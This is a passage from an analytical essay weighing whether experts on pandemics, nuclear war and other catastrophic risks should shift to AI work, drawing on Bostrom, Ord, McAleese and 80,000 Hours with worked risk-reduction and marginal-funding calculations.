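PreventionWeb's *Four new horsemen of an apocalypse* describes a study comparing AI with pandemics, solar flares and supervolcanoes, which finds that AI most likely poses the highest global catastrophic and existential risk of the four. The ranking treats AI as a danger in its own right, so it supports the case for concentration based on direct AI risk, not the case based on AI as a risk factor for other catastrophes.

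### Which risks RAND expected to change

Willis and colleagues also judged whether each of the six risks would change over the decade after 2024. They reviewed published research and gave probabilities only where they thought the evidence allowed it.

| Hazard | Expected change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Supervolcanoes | Steady or falling | Clear that supereruptions occur, weaker on their timing and global effects |
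| Asteroids and comets | Steady or falling | Geological record and observations of nearby objects |
| Climate change | Rising | Strong for temperatures in the near term, weaker for later decades |
| Nuclear war | Rising | Good on direct effects, but estimates of its likelihood this century range from negligible to over 80 per cent |
| Pandemics | Rising | Strong for natural pandemics, little for laboratory accidents and engineered pathogens |
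| AI | Apparently rising, by an unknown amount | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

The assessment attributes the rising risks to current or expected human activities and names four factors behind them: the pace and nature of technological change, the maturity of global governance, failures of human development that threaten social stability, and interactions among the hazards. AI is part of the first factor and may affect the others, but much of the increase has other causes. Greenhouse gases are accumulating mainly because people burn fossil fuels, and natural pandemics become more likely as people move into wild habitats. The assessment describes AI as amplifying the risks from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, but not those from asteroids or volcanoes.

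Since 2024, researchers have published the first large laboratory trial of novices using chatbots, and AISI has estimated how fast AI hacking skill is growing. Researchers still cannot convert these results into a reliable probability of catastrophe. For nuclear war, the clearest change since 2024 is the expiry of New START, which had little to do with AI. AI's effect is now best documented for cyber attack, which was not among the six hazards that Congress listed in 2022.

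Premise 1 therefore holds much better for some risks than for others. It is well supported for biology and cyber attack, though the claim that cyber attack will lead to a global catastrophe has much less support. For nuclear war and great-power rivalry it is plausible, but no one has a sound estimate of the effect. The direct effect on climate change is probably small, and the effect on asteroids and volcanoes is close to nothing. Advocates can still say that AI affects every risk by weakening politics. Even if that is true, a volcanologist may have no reason to change fields, while a biosecurity specialist has a much stronger reason to learn about AI.

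## Whether AI could lower the other risks

A biosecurity specialist who accepts that AI makes epidemics more likely might still want AI to advance if better AI would later make epidemics rare. Premise 2 of the concentration argument, that well-managed AI could lower the other risks, has a strong and a modest form. The strong form is that an aligned superintelligence would largely end the other risks. The modest form is only that present and near-term AI tools help people defend against them. The case for the strong form consists of theory and rough calculations because nobody has built a superintelligence, whereas researchers can test the tools.

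### State risks, step risks and the order of technologies

Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) gave an early version of the strong form. He found it hard to think of a problem that a superintelligence could not at least help to solve. He also expected someone to build one sooner or later if it was possible, so people would have to face its dangers in any case. If advanced nanotechnology came first, they would have to survive the dangers of both, but a superintelligence that came first and went well could protect them from nanotechnology. He concluded that the overall risk would be lowest if people built superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter used similar reasoning.

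Suppose nanotechnology carries a 10 per cent risk of existential catastrophe and superintelligence a 20 per cent risk (both figures are invented). Facing nanotechnology and then superintelligence gives a total risk of 28 per cent. Building superintelligence first gives 20 per cent, if it removes the risk from nanotechnology completely. But hurrying to build it first leaves less time to make it safe. If the rush raised the risk from superintelligence to 30 per cent, building it first would be slightly more dangerous than facing nanotechnology first.

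In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. A state risk comes from remaining in a vulnerable condition, so it accumulates over time. For example, if nobody can deflect an asteroid, one is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029 (EA Forum, *State vs. step risk*). A step risk comes from a transition, such as the creation of the first superintelligence, and people face it once. Waiting does not by itself increase a step risk, and may reduce it if people use the time to prepare.

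The distinction between state risks and step risks weakens the case for hurrying AI. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of the book, Bostrom judged the state risks of the period before AI to be low compared with the step risk from AI. This was a big reason he thought faster progress in computer hardware was probably undesirable. Hurrying still makes sense if other step risks, such as those from new biotechnology, are large and close.

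In the same summary, Kenzi Amodei objects that the other risks may be larger than Bostrom supposed. Astronomers can detect about ten thousand billion billion stars and have found no sign of a civilisation that has spread among them, so something must usually stop life from getting that far. A hostile AI that spread across space would also be visible, so AI is an unlikely explanation, and some other danger may lie ahead. The argument weakens if the main obstacle is already behind us, for instance because life rarely begins. One commenter thought this more likely, since the known risks together do not look deadly enough to stop nearly every civilisation.

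### What a one-year delay changes

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) estimates how total existential risk would change if superintelligence arrived a year later. Alignment researchers would have another year to work, which should lower the risk from AI. But people would also face the other risks for another year without a superintelligence to help them.

To estimate the gain, McAleese first put the chance that a superintelligence built in 2022 would cause an existential catastrophe at 50 per cent. He thought the figure must be higher than Ord's 10 per cent, which allows for a lot of future safety work, and lower than the 90 per cent or so that he considered possible with no alignment work. He then guessed that each year of research would remove about 1 percentage point, so researchers would need about 50 years to bring the risk close to zero.

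McAleese used Ord's figures for the state risks to estimate how much risk a delay would add. Over a century, these are about one in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, and about one in 10,000 each for natural pandemics and all other natural risks. They add up to 0.32 per cent a century, or about 0.003 per cent a year. By this estimate, a one-year delay removes about 300 times as much risk as it adds, and McAleese remarks that people could wait 1,000 years without much state risk building up.

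The other step risks are much larger. McAleese combines Ord's estimates of one in 30 for engineered pandemics, one in 30 for unforeseen risks of human origin and one in 50 for other risks of human origin. If these are independent, the combined risk is about 8 per cent, close to Ord's 10 per cent for AI. McAleese infers that speeding up AI might lower total risk if these other step risks were higher than the risk from AI, or were rising.

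However, comparing totals for a century doesn't show how much a one-year delay changes the risk. If the other step risks are spread evenly over the century, a year's delay adds only about 0.08 percentage points of risk from them. The first row of the table uses McAleese's figures, and the other rows change his assumptions.

| Assumptions | AI risk removed by a one-year delay (points) | Other risk added (points) | Effect of delay on total risk |
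|---|---|---|---|
| State risks only | 1.0 | 0.003 | Large fall |
| State risks, plus other step risks over 100 years | 1.0 | 0.09 | Large fall |
| The same, but the other step risks all come within 10 years | 1.0 | 0.85 | Slight fall |
| Step risks over 100 years, alignment progress ten times slower | 0.1 | 0.09 | Almost none |
| Step risks within 10 years, alignment progress ten times slower | 0.1 | 0.85 | Rise |

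The result depends on how fast alignment research lowers AI risk and how much other step risk comes during the wait, and the state risks hardly affect it. The 50 per cent starting point matters mainly because McAleese's annual gain scales with it. If the risk began at 10 per cent and researchers still needed 50 years, each year would remove 0.2 percentage points, more than twice the 0.09 points in the second row. McAleese argues that estimates of the right order of magnitude are good enough for such comparisons. That holds for the state risks, but the gap in the second row is only about elevenfold, so overestimating alignment progress by a factor of ten would almost close it.

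Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI is likely to produce a century of technological progress in a decade, even under conservative assumptions. This is a reason to take the ten-year rows seriously, since dangerous biotechnology and nanotechnology might then arrive within a few years of each other. But because AI would cause this acceleration, a delay that slowed AI research in general would also slow the other technologies, and the loss from it would be less than 0.85 points a year. Faster science would probably speed up alignment research too.

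Delay can also have side effects that the table leaves out. McAleese warns that computers would keep improving, so more organisations could afford to build a superintelligence, including some too poor to employ safety teams. A war between great powers could end the cooperation needed to maintain the delay.

### How long to wait

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* calculates the best moment to launch a superintelligence. Humanity succeeds only if no other catastrophe happens before the launch and the launch itself goes well, so the model multiplies the two probabilities. Waiting is worthwhile as long as it raises the chance of a good launch by a larger proportion than the chance of another catastrophe in the meantime. If the other risks stay at a constant rate h per year and AI risk falls at a constant proportional rate g, the best moment comes when:

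AI risk = h / (h + g)

With the essay's example values, 0.1 per cent a year for h and 10 per cent a year for g, this is about 1 per cent. Falling to that level from McAleese's 50 per cent would take almost 40 years. He assumed steady progress, while this model has diminishing returns, but both support a long wait.

A government that cares mostly about its own survival may choose differently. If it thought it had a 1 per cent chance each year of being destroyed in a nuclear war, it would launch under the formula once AI risk fell to about 9 per cent. According to the essay, spreading a new safety technique could then increase the danger. Suppose the technique cut AI risk from 15 to 8 per cent. The government would launch at once, although humanity as a whole would do better to wait until the risk fell to 1 per cent. Diplomats could therefore reduce the pressure to launch a dangerous AI system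 by making that government feel safer from nuclear attack.

Bostrom returned to the question in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence could extend this to about 1,400 years by ending ageing. Launching immediately then raises life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97 per cent. If success meant only 20 more years of life, the threshold would be about 33 per cent. When he allows for safety progress, the best delay is usually no more than a few years, unless the initial risk is very high and progress is slow. For many settings he favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

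These results give little support to premise 2, because the benefit comes mainly from curing disease and ageing. Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist, and leaves for later work the question of which date would minimise existential risk. Someone who cares about future generations should wait much longer than his tables suggest if waiting makes survival more likely. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls Bostrom's position abhorrent in present circumstances.

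### Biological risk could rise first

An aligned superintelligence might prevent pandemics, but less capable AI will come before it. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) argues that the period in between will be dangerous even if chatbots refuse every harmful request. AI will speed up biology in general, and nobody can advance the whole science while hiding the parts needed to design a pathogen that kills everyone. If AI fits a century of progress into ten years, a malicious scientist might be able to make such a pathogen by 2036 instead of 2126. Governments would also have a tenth of the time to respond.

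The danger would last from the point when AI could speed up biological research until a superintelligence could stop anyone from misusing the results. A faster transition would shorten this period and reduce biological risk, but it would also leave less time to solve alignment, which could make an AI takeover more likely. According to the post, stopping all misuse would also require AI, or a government using it, to control what every scientist does.

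Several commenters disagreed. One thought that published research on making viruses more dangerous shows that a state with a modest budget could already engineer a world-ending pathogen, so some risk already exists. Another objected that the post assumes AI will speed up biology but not the work of managing it. A third suggested steering AI towards monitoring for outbreaks and early signs of a weapons project, which would gain time without giving anyone total control.

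The post makes a good case against rushing to build superintelligence as a cure for biological risk. But its standard for success is eliminating the risk of extinction, whereas Premise 2 requires only that AI lower the risk. Better ventilation and faster detection could save many lives even if a few people still knew how to make a dangerous virus.

### Alignment, control and lasting safety

The strong form also assumes that alignment succeeds and that whoever controls the system uses it to protect everyone. Suppose alignment has a 70 per cent chance of succeeding, there is then a 50 per cent chance that the controllers use the system this way, and doing so would remove 90 per cent of the other risks. The expected reduction is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 32 per cent, before counting the harm done if alignment fails.

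In his 2003 paper, Bostrom warned that the creators of a superintelligence might build it to serve only themselves. He also expected it to develop weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power safely. A government with such weapons could end the threat of nuclear war, but it could also dominate every other country. Rivals who expected this might attack first, just as they might if AI began to reveal where their submarines were.

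Weaker AI could also damage the institutions that would have to manage a superintelligence. FAI's *The Order of AI Risks Matters* (2023) argues that AI that is better than every human expert but not superhuman could be copied into billions of artificial workers and overwhelm existing institutions.

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that a short dangerous period will be followed by lasting safety. The question matters to people who value the very long-term future. Suppose that existential risk is one in six this century, as Ord estimates, and stays at that level in every later century. Humanity can then expect to survive about five more centuries. If the risk instead falls to one in 1,000 after this century and stays there, humanity can expect to survive about 830 more. Halving this century's risk adds half a century to expected survival in the first case and about 83 centuries in the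 second.

Superintelligence is one of the few proposed ways to bring risk down that far, so advocates of the strong form have to explain why its protection would last. A single system might keep the peace for a century and then fail, or another country might build a hostile rival. Wealth is another possible source of lasting safety. Bostrom's 2026 paper describes a model by Aschenbrenner (2020) in which the present is a "time of perils" because people can already build doomsday technologies but are not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. In that model, faster growth shortens the dangerous period, even if it raises near-term risk. Thorstad's objection matters less to someone who wants to prevent a pandemic in the next 20 years, because even temporary protection would be valuable.

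### Tools that defenders use now

The modest form has the most evidence in software repair. In August 2025 DARPA, the US defence research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which AI systems searched widely used open-source software for flaws that the organisers had planted. The systems found most of the planted flaws, patched many, and also discovered real ones. AISI reported that defenders have since made further advances with newer models. One commenter on the biological-risk post argued that even a short head start lets defenders patch every flaw that Anthropic's Mythos model can find. That outcome depends on developers limiting access at first and on companies installing the patches before attackers catch up.

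A software company can send the same patch to millions of computers overnight, but biological defence is slower. Even when AI helps to find a promising vaccine, people still have to test it, manufacture it and persuade the public to accept it. Another commenter thought defenders have the advantage in most of cyber security but saw no similar advantage in biology, where the whole living world is open to attack.

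AI tools are already used to detect disease outbreaks. The World Health Organization's Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources system searches news and other public reports for signs of outbreaks, and the organisation released a version with more AI features in October 2025. Analysts still have to decide which signals are real, local health workers have to investigate them, and governments have to act on the earlier warnings for them to save lives.

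Vaccine design is further from routine use. In 2025 researchers at MIT reported on VaxSeer, an AI system that predicts which influenza strains a vaccine should contain. In tests on past seasons, it often chose strains that matched the circulating viruses better than the ones the World Health Organization had recommended. These tests do not show how many infections the system would have prevented. They also dealt with seasonal influenza, for which scientists have decades of data, whereas they would have none for a new engineered virus.

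Using AI to verify arms treaties is still mostly a proposal. The software that already sorts satellite images for American analysts could help inspectors count missile silos or notice construction at a closed test site. But counting launchers only helps if a treaty limits them, and New START has expired. Satellite images also cannot show how many warheads a missile carries, which is one reason the treaty included on-site inspections. Better tracking could make governments less willing to sign a treaty if they feared it would reveal targets as well as violations.

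Market forces alone may not produce enough defensive tools. Fist, Burga and Hwang write in *Preparing for Launch*, an essay from the American think tank Institute for Progress, that AI will not "neutralize the new risks it creates by default". They say too few projects use AI to build technologies that help defenders more than attackers, and call for public investment in such technologies. The Federation of American Scientists similarly recommends delaying broad access to capabilities that favour attackers while strengthening AI for cyber defence and other protective uses. These recommendations for future policy are not evidence that AI has already lowered any catastrophic risk.

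### What to work on

People who accept the strong form can still disagree about how fast to develop AI. Someone who expects other dangerous technologies within a few years, and little progress on alignment, has a reason to speed up. McAleese's figures support caution. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 to give the world time to prepare. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, McAleese's rate of progress implies that the delay would remove about 10 points of AI risk and add about 0.9 points from the other risks in the second row of the table.

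Alignment research is useful whether superintelligence comes early or late, because it lowers the risk of launching it. Some advocates claim that an aligned superintelligence would make work on other causes pointless. McAleese also recommends research on the other existential risks, partly because reducing them would let people delay superintelligence more safely if alignment proved difficult. Better pandemic defences, for instance, would make each year of waiting less dangerous.

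The modest form requires people who know the field they are defending. An AI developer can build a system that flags unusual clusters of illness, but an epidemiologist knows which clusters are probably reporting errors and which hospitals report late. In arms control, a programmer could train software to recognise missile launchers, but the negotiators would have to know which images each government would agree to share and what an inspector would need to see before accusing anyone of cheating.

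## Does it follow that researchers should work on AI first?

"Working on AI" could mean training software to recognise missile launchers, negotiating how arms inspectors may use that software, or studying how to align a superintelligence. Premise 3 of the concentration argument holds that work on AI can change AI's effects on the other risks, and premise 4 holds that it does more than the same effort inside the other fields. Whether either premise is true depends on the kind of work.

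### Three meanings of working on AI

Besides general AI work and intersection work, "work on AI" can mean work in another risk field that takes AI into account. For example, a public-health agency might plan for more engineered outbreaks because it expects AI to help attackers. Its staff need to know roughly what AI can do, but they work mainly on ventilation, vaccines and disease surveillance.

| Meaning | Examples | Evidence that bears on it directly |
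|---|---|---|
| General AI work | Alignment research, safety rules for all advanced models | Estimates of direct AI risk, such as Ord's one in ten |
| Intersection work | Blocking a chatbot's help with viruses, testing officers and warning software together | Laboratory trials of novices, AISI's hacking tests, simulated nuclear crises |
| Field work that takes account of AI | Screening DNA orders, cleaner indoor air, policies that give leaders more time to decide | Forecasts of how far such measures cut the risk, including the part AI adds |

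It is easy to use evidence for one kind of work to support another. Trials in which novices used chatbots are a reason to control what chatbots tell people about viruses, but they are not evidence that anyone can align a superintelligence. Someone who reads that AI raises biological risk may still conclude that alignment research deserves more money. People can make the opposite mistake with Ord's estimate, which supports alignment research but gives a nuclear specialist no reason to study warning software. The Forecasting Research Institute's forecast about safeguards covered AI and biological safeguards together, so it does not support any single kind of work.

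A broad definition of "work on AI" makes the concentration argument easier to accept but also less demanding. When 80,000 Hours moved its focus to AGI, its staff said they would judge work by how much it helps AI go better, not by how closely it relates to AI. By that standard, a diplomat who calms relations between the United States and China may already be working on AI. The argument gives her a reason to change careers only if "work on AI" is defined more narrowly.

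Premise 3 also requires that the work reduce risk rather than increase it. Some effective altruists argue that people worried about AI have sped up its development by founding and funding AI companies. Luke Muehlhauser, an AI governance grantmaker, reportedly found almost all the projects he looked into about as likely to do harm as good. The effects of those projects depend on how companies and governments react. A filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to culture a virus is much less likely to backfire, so premise 3 is stronger for some intersection work than for general AI work.

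### The case for putting AI first

In *Longtermists Should Work on AI*, simeon_c and Amber Dawn (2022) forcefully defend general AI work. They address longtermists, people who believe that most of what matters morally lies in the future. They argue that longtermists should want humanity to survive, and should want the things they value, such as knowledge and happiness, to start growing quickly and soon, because small early differences compound over a long time.

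Superintelligence could affect both aims more than anything else. It might be misaligned and kill everyone, or misaligned but harmless, or aligned and able to speed up progress of every kind. Because simeon_c and Amber Dawn expect the outcome to be either extremely good or extremely bad, they think nearly all longtermists who put impact above everything else should work on AI. They are more than 75 per cent confident in this claim.

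The argument combines direct AI risk with the strong form of premise 2, and never uses AI's effects on nuclear war or pandemics.

simeon_c and Amber Dawn also explain why they would not divide effort among several risks. Spreading resources makes sense when causes are comparable or when extra work on one of them soon achieves much less. They think AI has no rival in what people stand to gain or lose, and that work on it would still do more than the alternatives after returns had begun to fall. Ord's estimate for unaligned AI is three times his estimate for engineered pandemics, and they believe he greatly overstated the pandemic risk. To kill everyone, they argue, a virus would probably have to spread unnoticed for a long time. They expect metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample, to make that much harder within a few years.

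They also don't think that most biologists should stay in biology. They define work on AI to include managing projects, raising money, gaining political influence, studying evolution and even writing fiction about plausible futures. This definition is wide enough that almost anyone could find a role, but it also weakens the comparison, because these roles may typically be far less valuable than the best alignment research.

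Commenters on the post focused on the other risks. One agreed that AGI would settle most of the future's value, but pointed out that humanity has to survive until then. Someone with an unusual talent for nuclear policy might therefore reduce existential risk more by working on that than on AI. Catastrophes short of extinction could also change who builds AGI and how carefully. When simeon_c asked for a story, with probabilities, in which a pandemic kills everyone, another commenter replied that publishing a detailed one could help someone carry it out. This makes the risks harder to compare, because alignment researchers can discuss their worst cases in public more freely than biosecurity specialists can. The absence of a published scenario is therefore only weak evidence that biological risk is small.

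simeon_c then tried some arithmetic. Suppose one collapse of civilisation in ten permanently ended humanity's hopes, and that AI carries a 10 per cent existential risk. A biological collapse would need a 5 per cent chance this century to justify sending even one longtermist in 20 into biosecurity, because 5 per cent times a tenth is 0.5 per cent, a twentieth of the AI figure. He assumed that the first few thousand people in a field achieve about as much each. But if that were true, everyone should work on AI, and there would be no reason to send even one in 20 elsewhere. Dividing people in proportion to the risks makes sense only if each additional person achieves less than the one before. His sum also counts only existential catastrophes. Someone who wants to prevent any collapse of civilisation would count the full 5 per cent.

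### Would AI make other work useless?

simeon_c and Amber Dawn argue that work on AI outweighs other work. Some people make a different claim, that AI undercuts other work by removing its point. Researchers who compare causes for effective altruists have examined three versions of this claim and found all of them weaker than they look.

The most optimistic version of the argument is that an aligned superintelligence will solve the other problems, so there is no need to work on them now. This requires AGI to arrive soon, alignment to succeed, and the other problems to persist for lack of intelligence. One reply is that even a few years of lower risk before then are worth having. Another is that the same reasoning implies AI will solve AI safety, yet few people conclude that alignment research is pointless. The assumption about intelligence is a bigger weakness. Scientists have already developed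 very good treatments for HIV, but political changes in the United States have since removed money and organisations that helped to deliver them.

The same researchers suggest asking how many kinds of progress a project needs, whether AI is good at each kind, and whether opponents will use AI too. By this test, AI might well design a new vaccine, but it is unlikely to secure an arms treaty, because that needs the consent of rival governments, which will also have AI to help them find ways around it. Enforcing a treaty might become easier after a superintelligence arrives, but only if whoever controls the superintelligence wants the treaty kept.

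The pessimistic version of the argument holds that misaligned AI will probably kill everyone, so nothing else matters unless people prevent that. This argument works only if disaster is very likely. If the chance is 10 per cent, a project to prevent pandemics keeps about 90 per cent of its value, because people will probably survive to benefit from it. If the chance is 90 per cent, the project keeps about 10 per cent. Critics also point out that a full-scale nuclear war would make most other work pointless, yet nobody concludes that we should work only on preventing one. AI differs in degree, since many people consider an AI catastrophe more likely than a nuclear one, and easier to influence while the technology is still developing.

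Others accept neither extreme and recommend waiting. They argue that AI will change technology, politics and the economy so much that today's plans will be obsolete, so it is better to save money and start again after the changes. This assumes that what specialists now know will become useless and that a field can restart when needed. But some knowledge will last, such as how a virus spreads through a building, and a field that stops work may also lose the people who would have restarted it. And if nobody can predict what will be useful after AGI arrives, that is just as much a reason to doubt today's work on AI.

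All three versions assume that everything valuable depends on how the transition to advanced AI goes, and that only direct work on AI affects it. Earlier predictions about a decisive technology are a reason for caution. In 1951 Bertrand Russell expected one of three outcomes by the end of the century, unless something unforeseeable happened: the end of human life, a return to barbarism, or a world government with a monopoly of the major weapons. None of these happened, and diplomacy, conventional armies and international agreements continued to matter. AI may prove more transformative than the atomic bomb, but work in other fields could still affect how the transition goes. For example, health agencies that learn to share data on outbreaks may also learn how to cooperate in an AI emergency.

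AI can make work on other risks more valuable. Suppose 100 people want to make a biological weapon, 90 fail for lack of knowledge, and checks on suppliers stop half of the remaining ten. The checks prevent five attempts. If AI halves the number who lack the knowledge to 45, the same checks stop half of the remaining 55, or more than 27. The case for working on supplier checks therefore gets stronger as AI gives more people the necessary knowledge.

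These replies do little to weaken the original argument for working on AI first. One critic of the researchers' analysis noted that other work could keep all its value and still be worth far less than work on AI. Another suggested the moderate claim that AI lowers the value of other work by 50 to 90 per cent. Judging either claim requires comparing the two kinds of work directly.

### What the next dollar buys

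80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* assesses problems on three factors: the scale of a problem, how much of it doubling the effort would solve, and how much effort already goes into it. It recommends counting benefits to other problems as part of the scale. AI's effects on pandemics and nuclear war therefore belong in the case for working on AI, but only as part of one of the three factors.

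The amount of existing effort matters because people usually take the best opportunities first. In an essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed that the total benefit from a field tends to grow with the logarithm of the resources invested, which he explained by the field's mixture of easy and hard problems. If a field has ten problems that cost $1 million each to solve, ten that cost $10 million and ten that cost $100 million, all equally valuable, then the first $10 million solves ten problems, the next $100 million solves another ten, and the last ten take a further $1 billion. Each equal gain costs ten times as much as the one before. He found the same pattern in American drug approvals, which stayed roughly constant from year to year while research spending grew exponentially.

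Suppose that the risk in each field falls in this way. Let r, the reducible risk, be the number of percentage points by which the risk falls each time spending is multiplied by about 2.7 (the mathematical constant e), and let S be current spending. Then:

benefit of the next dollar = r / S

If two fields have the same reducible risk and one has a tenth of the other's funding, an extra dollar reduces risk ten times as much in the field with less funding. For a reducible risk of 1 point, an extra $1 million would lower the risk by 0.001 points in a field that spends $1 billion a year and by 0.01 points in one that spends $100 million.

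The next table uses invented figures. In it, general AI work can reduce four times as much risk as work in either of the other two fields, because it lowers direct AI risk and part of the risk that AI adds to those fields.

| Field | Reducible risk (points) | Annual spending | Benefit of the next $1 million (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI work | 2 | $1,000 million | 0.002 |
| Biological field work | 0.5 | $250 million | 0.002 |
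| Nuclear field work | 0.5 | $50 million | 0.010 |

The next dollar is best spent on nuclear work, even though AI is the largest problem. Adding $200 million to the nuclear budget would lower total risk by about 0.8 points, compared with less than 0.4 points for the same sum spent on general AI work. After that, an extra dollar would lower risk equally in either field. Even if one accepts the moderate claim and cuts the value of nuclear work by 70 per cent because AI may soon overtake it, the next $1 million spent there would still lower total risk by 0.003 points, more than it would in AI work.

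"AI first" can therefore mean that AI should get the largest share of the total budget, or that it should get the next dollar. If a single donor controlled the whole $1,300 million in the table, the best split would be in proportion to each field's reducible risk, with two thirds going to AI and a sixth to each of the others. AI would get the largest share of the total, but it should not get the next dollar, because other donors have already given it more than its share. This split is close to Ord's Principle of Proportionality, except that it counts only the part of each risk that money can remove.

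By Ord's estimates, unaligned AI carries a hundred times as much existential risk as nuclear war. If doubling the money for either field removed the same fraction of its risk, an extra dollar would reduce existential risk more in nuclear work only if that field had less than a hundredth of AI's budget. For engineered pandemics, the threshold is a third of AI's budget. Someone who wants to prevent all global catastrophes, not only existential ones, would use a much larger figure for nuclear war. Much of the disagreement about whether AI should come first thus comes from what people are trying to prevent and how much money they think each field already has.

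*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that a large difference in scale usually still matters even if AI is much harder to influence than other problems. If doubling the effort on a typical problem solves 10 per cent of it, a problem ten times as hard would need about 1,000 times the effort to make the same progress, and one ten times as easy would need only a single doubling to solve it completely. Few problems lie outside those limits, so difficulty alone will seldom cancel a gap of several hundredfold in scale.

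Some do, however, and one reason is that nobody knows where to begin, as in the essay's example of teleportation. A commenter added that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the successor to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, saw no promising way to attack the core of the alignment problem. If so, general AI work could be at the far end of the range, while some intersection work, such as filtering a chatbot's answers, is still easy.

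### When the simple rule fails

Cotton-Barratt expects the logarithm to be a poor guide near the beginning and end of a field's life. He cites one attempt to count leading researchers, which found that returns in new fields grew more like the square root of effort. If that holds, a new field with a tenth of the money of an equally promising one offers about three times the benefit per dollar, not the ten times that the logarithm implies. AI safety is a young field, so its returns may be falling more slowly than the table assumes.

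Some projects achieve almost nothing until they reach a certain size. When Covid-19 appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it, so the formula would have given the first million dollars an extremely high value. But going from $1 million to $2 million would not have brought a vaccine appreciably closer. Screening DNA orders may work in a similar way, since a rule that covers half of all suppliers does little if attackers can order from the other half.

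*against neglectedness* goes further, arguing that when a problem pays off only once it is solved, as with eradicating a disease, the first necessary hour of work is worth as much as the last. Aligning a superintelligence may also be like this, if an almost aligned system would still be disastrous. A large existing budget is then not a reason to stay away, and may even be a reason to join. The essay objects to 80,000 Hours having rated nuclear security and climate change lower partly because others already worked on them.

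Thresholds also mean that funders have to consult each other. If a group of inspectors needs $40 million a year to keep working and several donors each reduce their grants a little, each cut may look harmless alone, but together they could close the group. When returns fall smoothly, by contrast, each donor can look at current budgets and fund the work where an extra dollar does the most good.

The formula also treats all dollars as equivalent, but researchers are less interchangeable than dollars. Suppose a nuclear specialist achieves ten units of work a year in her own field but would achieve only one in AI, and that a unit of AI work is worth three times as much as a unit of nuclear work. She does more good by staying (10 against 3), and moving would do more good only if a unit of AI work were worth more than ten times as much. A young machine-learning engineer with the opposite abilities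 should choose AI. A single recommendation for all researchers is therefore likely to be wrong for many of them.

These differences may be large. 80,000 Hours thinks that the top performers within a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median. *a pseudo mathematical formulation of direct work choice*, a response to simeon_c and Amber Dawn, weighs the size of each risk against what a particular person could do about it. It notes that the hundredfold limit on how much problems differ in difficulty was not an estimate for individuals. The difference could be larger for someone who is brilliant in one field and useless in another. But most people have some skills that transfer. A specialist in verifying arms treaties might do well on methods for checking compliance with an AI agreement, which is general AI work that few machine-learning engineers know how to do.

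Funders can move money between fields more easily than researchers can change fields. If a foundation ends a nuclear programme and funds alignment research instead, it gains alignment researchers only if there are some to hire. If the field is short of experienced people, the extra money may mostly raise salaries. The nuclear specialists will not become alignment researchers, and some will leave catastrophic-risk work altogether.

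### If AGI is only a few years away

Short AGI timelines strengthen the case for AI in one respect, because they make slow programmes elsewhere less valuable. If there is a 10 per cent chance each year that AGI arrives and makes a project irrelevant, a project that produces results after three years keeps about 73 per cent of its expected value, while one that takes 15 years keeps about 21 per cent. If the annual chance is 3 per cent, the shorter project keeps about 91 per cent and the longer one about 63 per cent. By this reasoning, AGI timelines matter more for a 15-year vaccine programme than for a short campaign for a law on DNA screening. The calculation overstates the loss for projects that would still matter after AGI arrives or that would influence the transition.

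The same timelines make experienced specialists more valuable now. If AGI is five years away and a biosecurity expert needs three to retrain, she will have two productive years before it arrives. She would also be absent from biosecurity when governments most needed her advice, just as AI began to help attackers. A critic of 80,000 Hours' move to AI made this point about nuclear specialists. The charity's staff largely agreed that nuclear and biological work remained important, but thought specialists should understand how short timelines might affect their plans. For instance, an arms controller who expects AGI in five years might put aside a new treaty that could take a decade to negotiate and instead try to persuade governments to keep untested AI out of warning systems.

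Students have no specialist knowledge to abandon, but they take time to become useful. The philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, estimated in 2025 that a typical 20-year-old member of a university group would need about three years before contributing much to AI safety, and so would start in 2028 at the earliest. If AGI came before then, a decision to study alignment would have made little difference.

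Some people argue that they should plan for an early AGI even if it is unlikely, because their work would matter most in that case. MacAskill doubts this. With more time, movements can grow, and people can learn more and make better decisions. An early transition would probably be chaotic and so harder for anyone to steer. He also thinks humanity's future would be worse on average after surviving a chaotic transition, so raising the chance of survival by a percentage point would do less good.

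### If the forecasts are wrong

MacAskill also sees a reasonable chance that AI will not surpass people within ten years, even with maximum investment. Progress would then probably slow, because investors could not keep multiplying their spending, and AGI might be much further off. A research community that had moved everyone to AI because it expected AGI soon would have neglected other risks in the meantime.

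Under logarithmic returns, a funder can allow for uncertainty about when AGI will arrive without a separate rule. Suppose the reducible risk for AI is 3.5 points if AGI arrives soon and 0.5 if it does not. At even odds the average is 2, the figure in the table, and AI should get 67 per cent of the money. If new evidence lowers the chance of early AGI to 40 per cent, the average falls to 1.7 and AI's share to 63 per cent. A funder who gave everything to whichever field looked best could move the whole budget in response to the same change, and the field that lost its money might be hard to rebuild.

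The case for hedging is weaker when a project must reach some threshold before it helps. A half-built vaccine factory protects nobody, so it is better to finish one project than to start several. Hedging makes more sense for a large funder or a community than for one person, who can usually pursue only one career at a time. She might hedge by learning enough about AI to notice when it changes her field, which is a much smaller commitment than leaving it.

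Hedging also doesn't justify giving every risk an equal share of the money. Someone who thinks AI is a hundred times as dangerous as nuclear war can diversify and still spend most of the money on AI.

### Spreading effort across the problems of the AI transition

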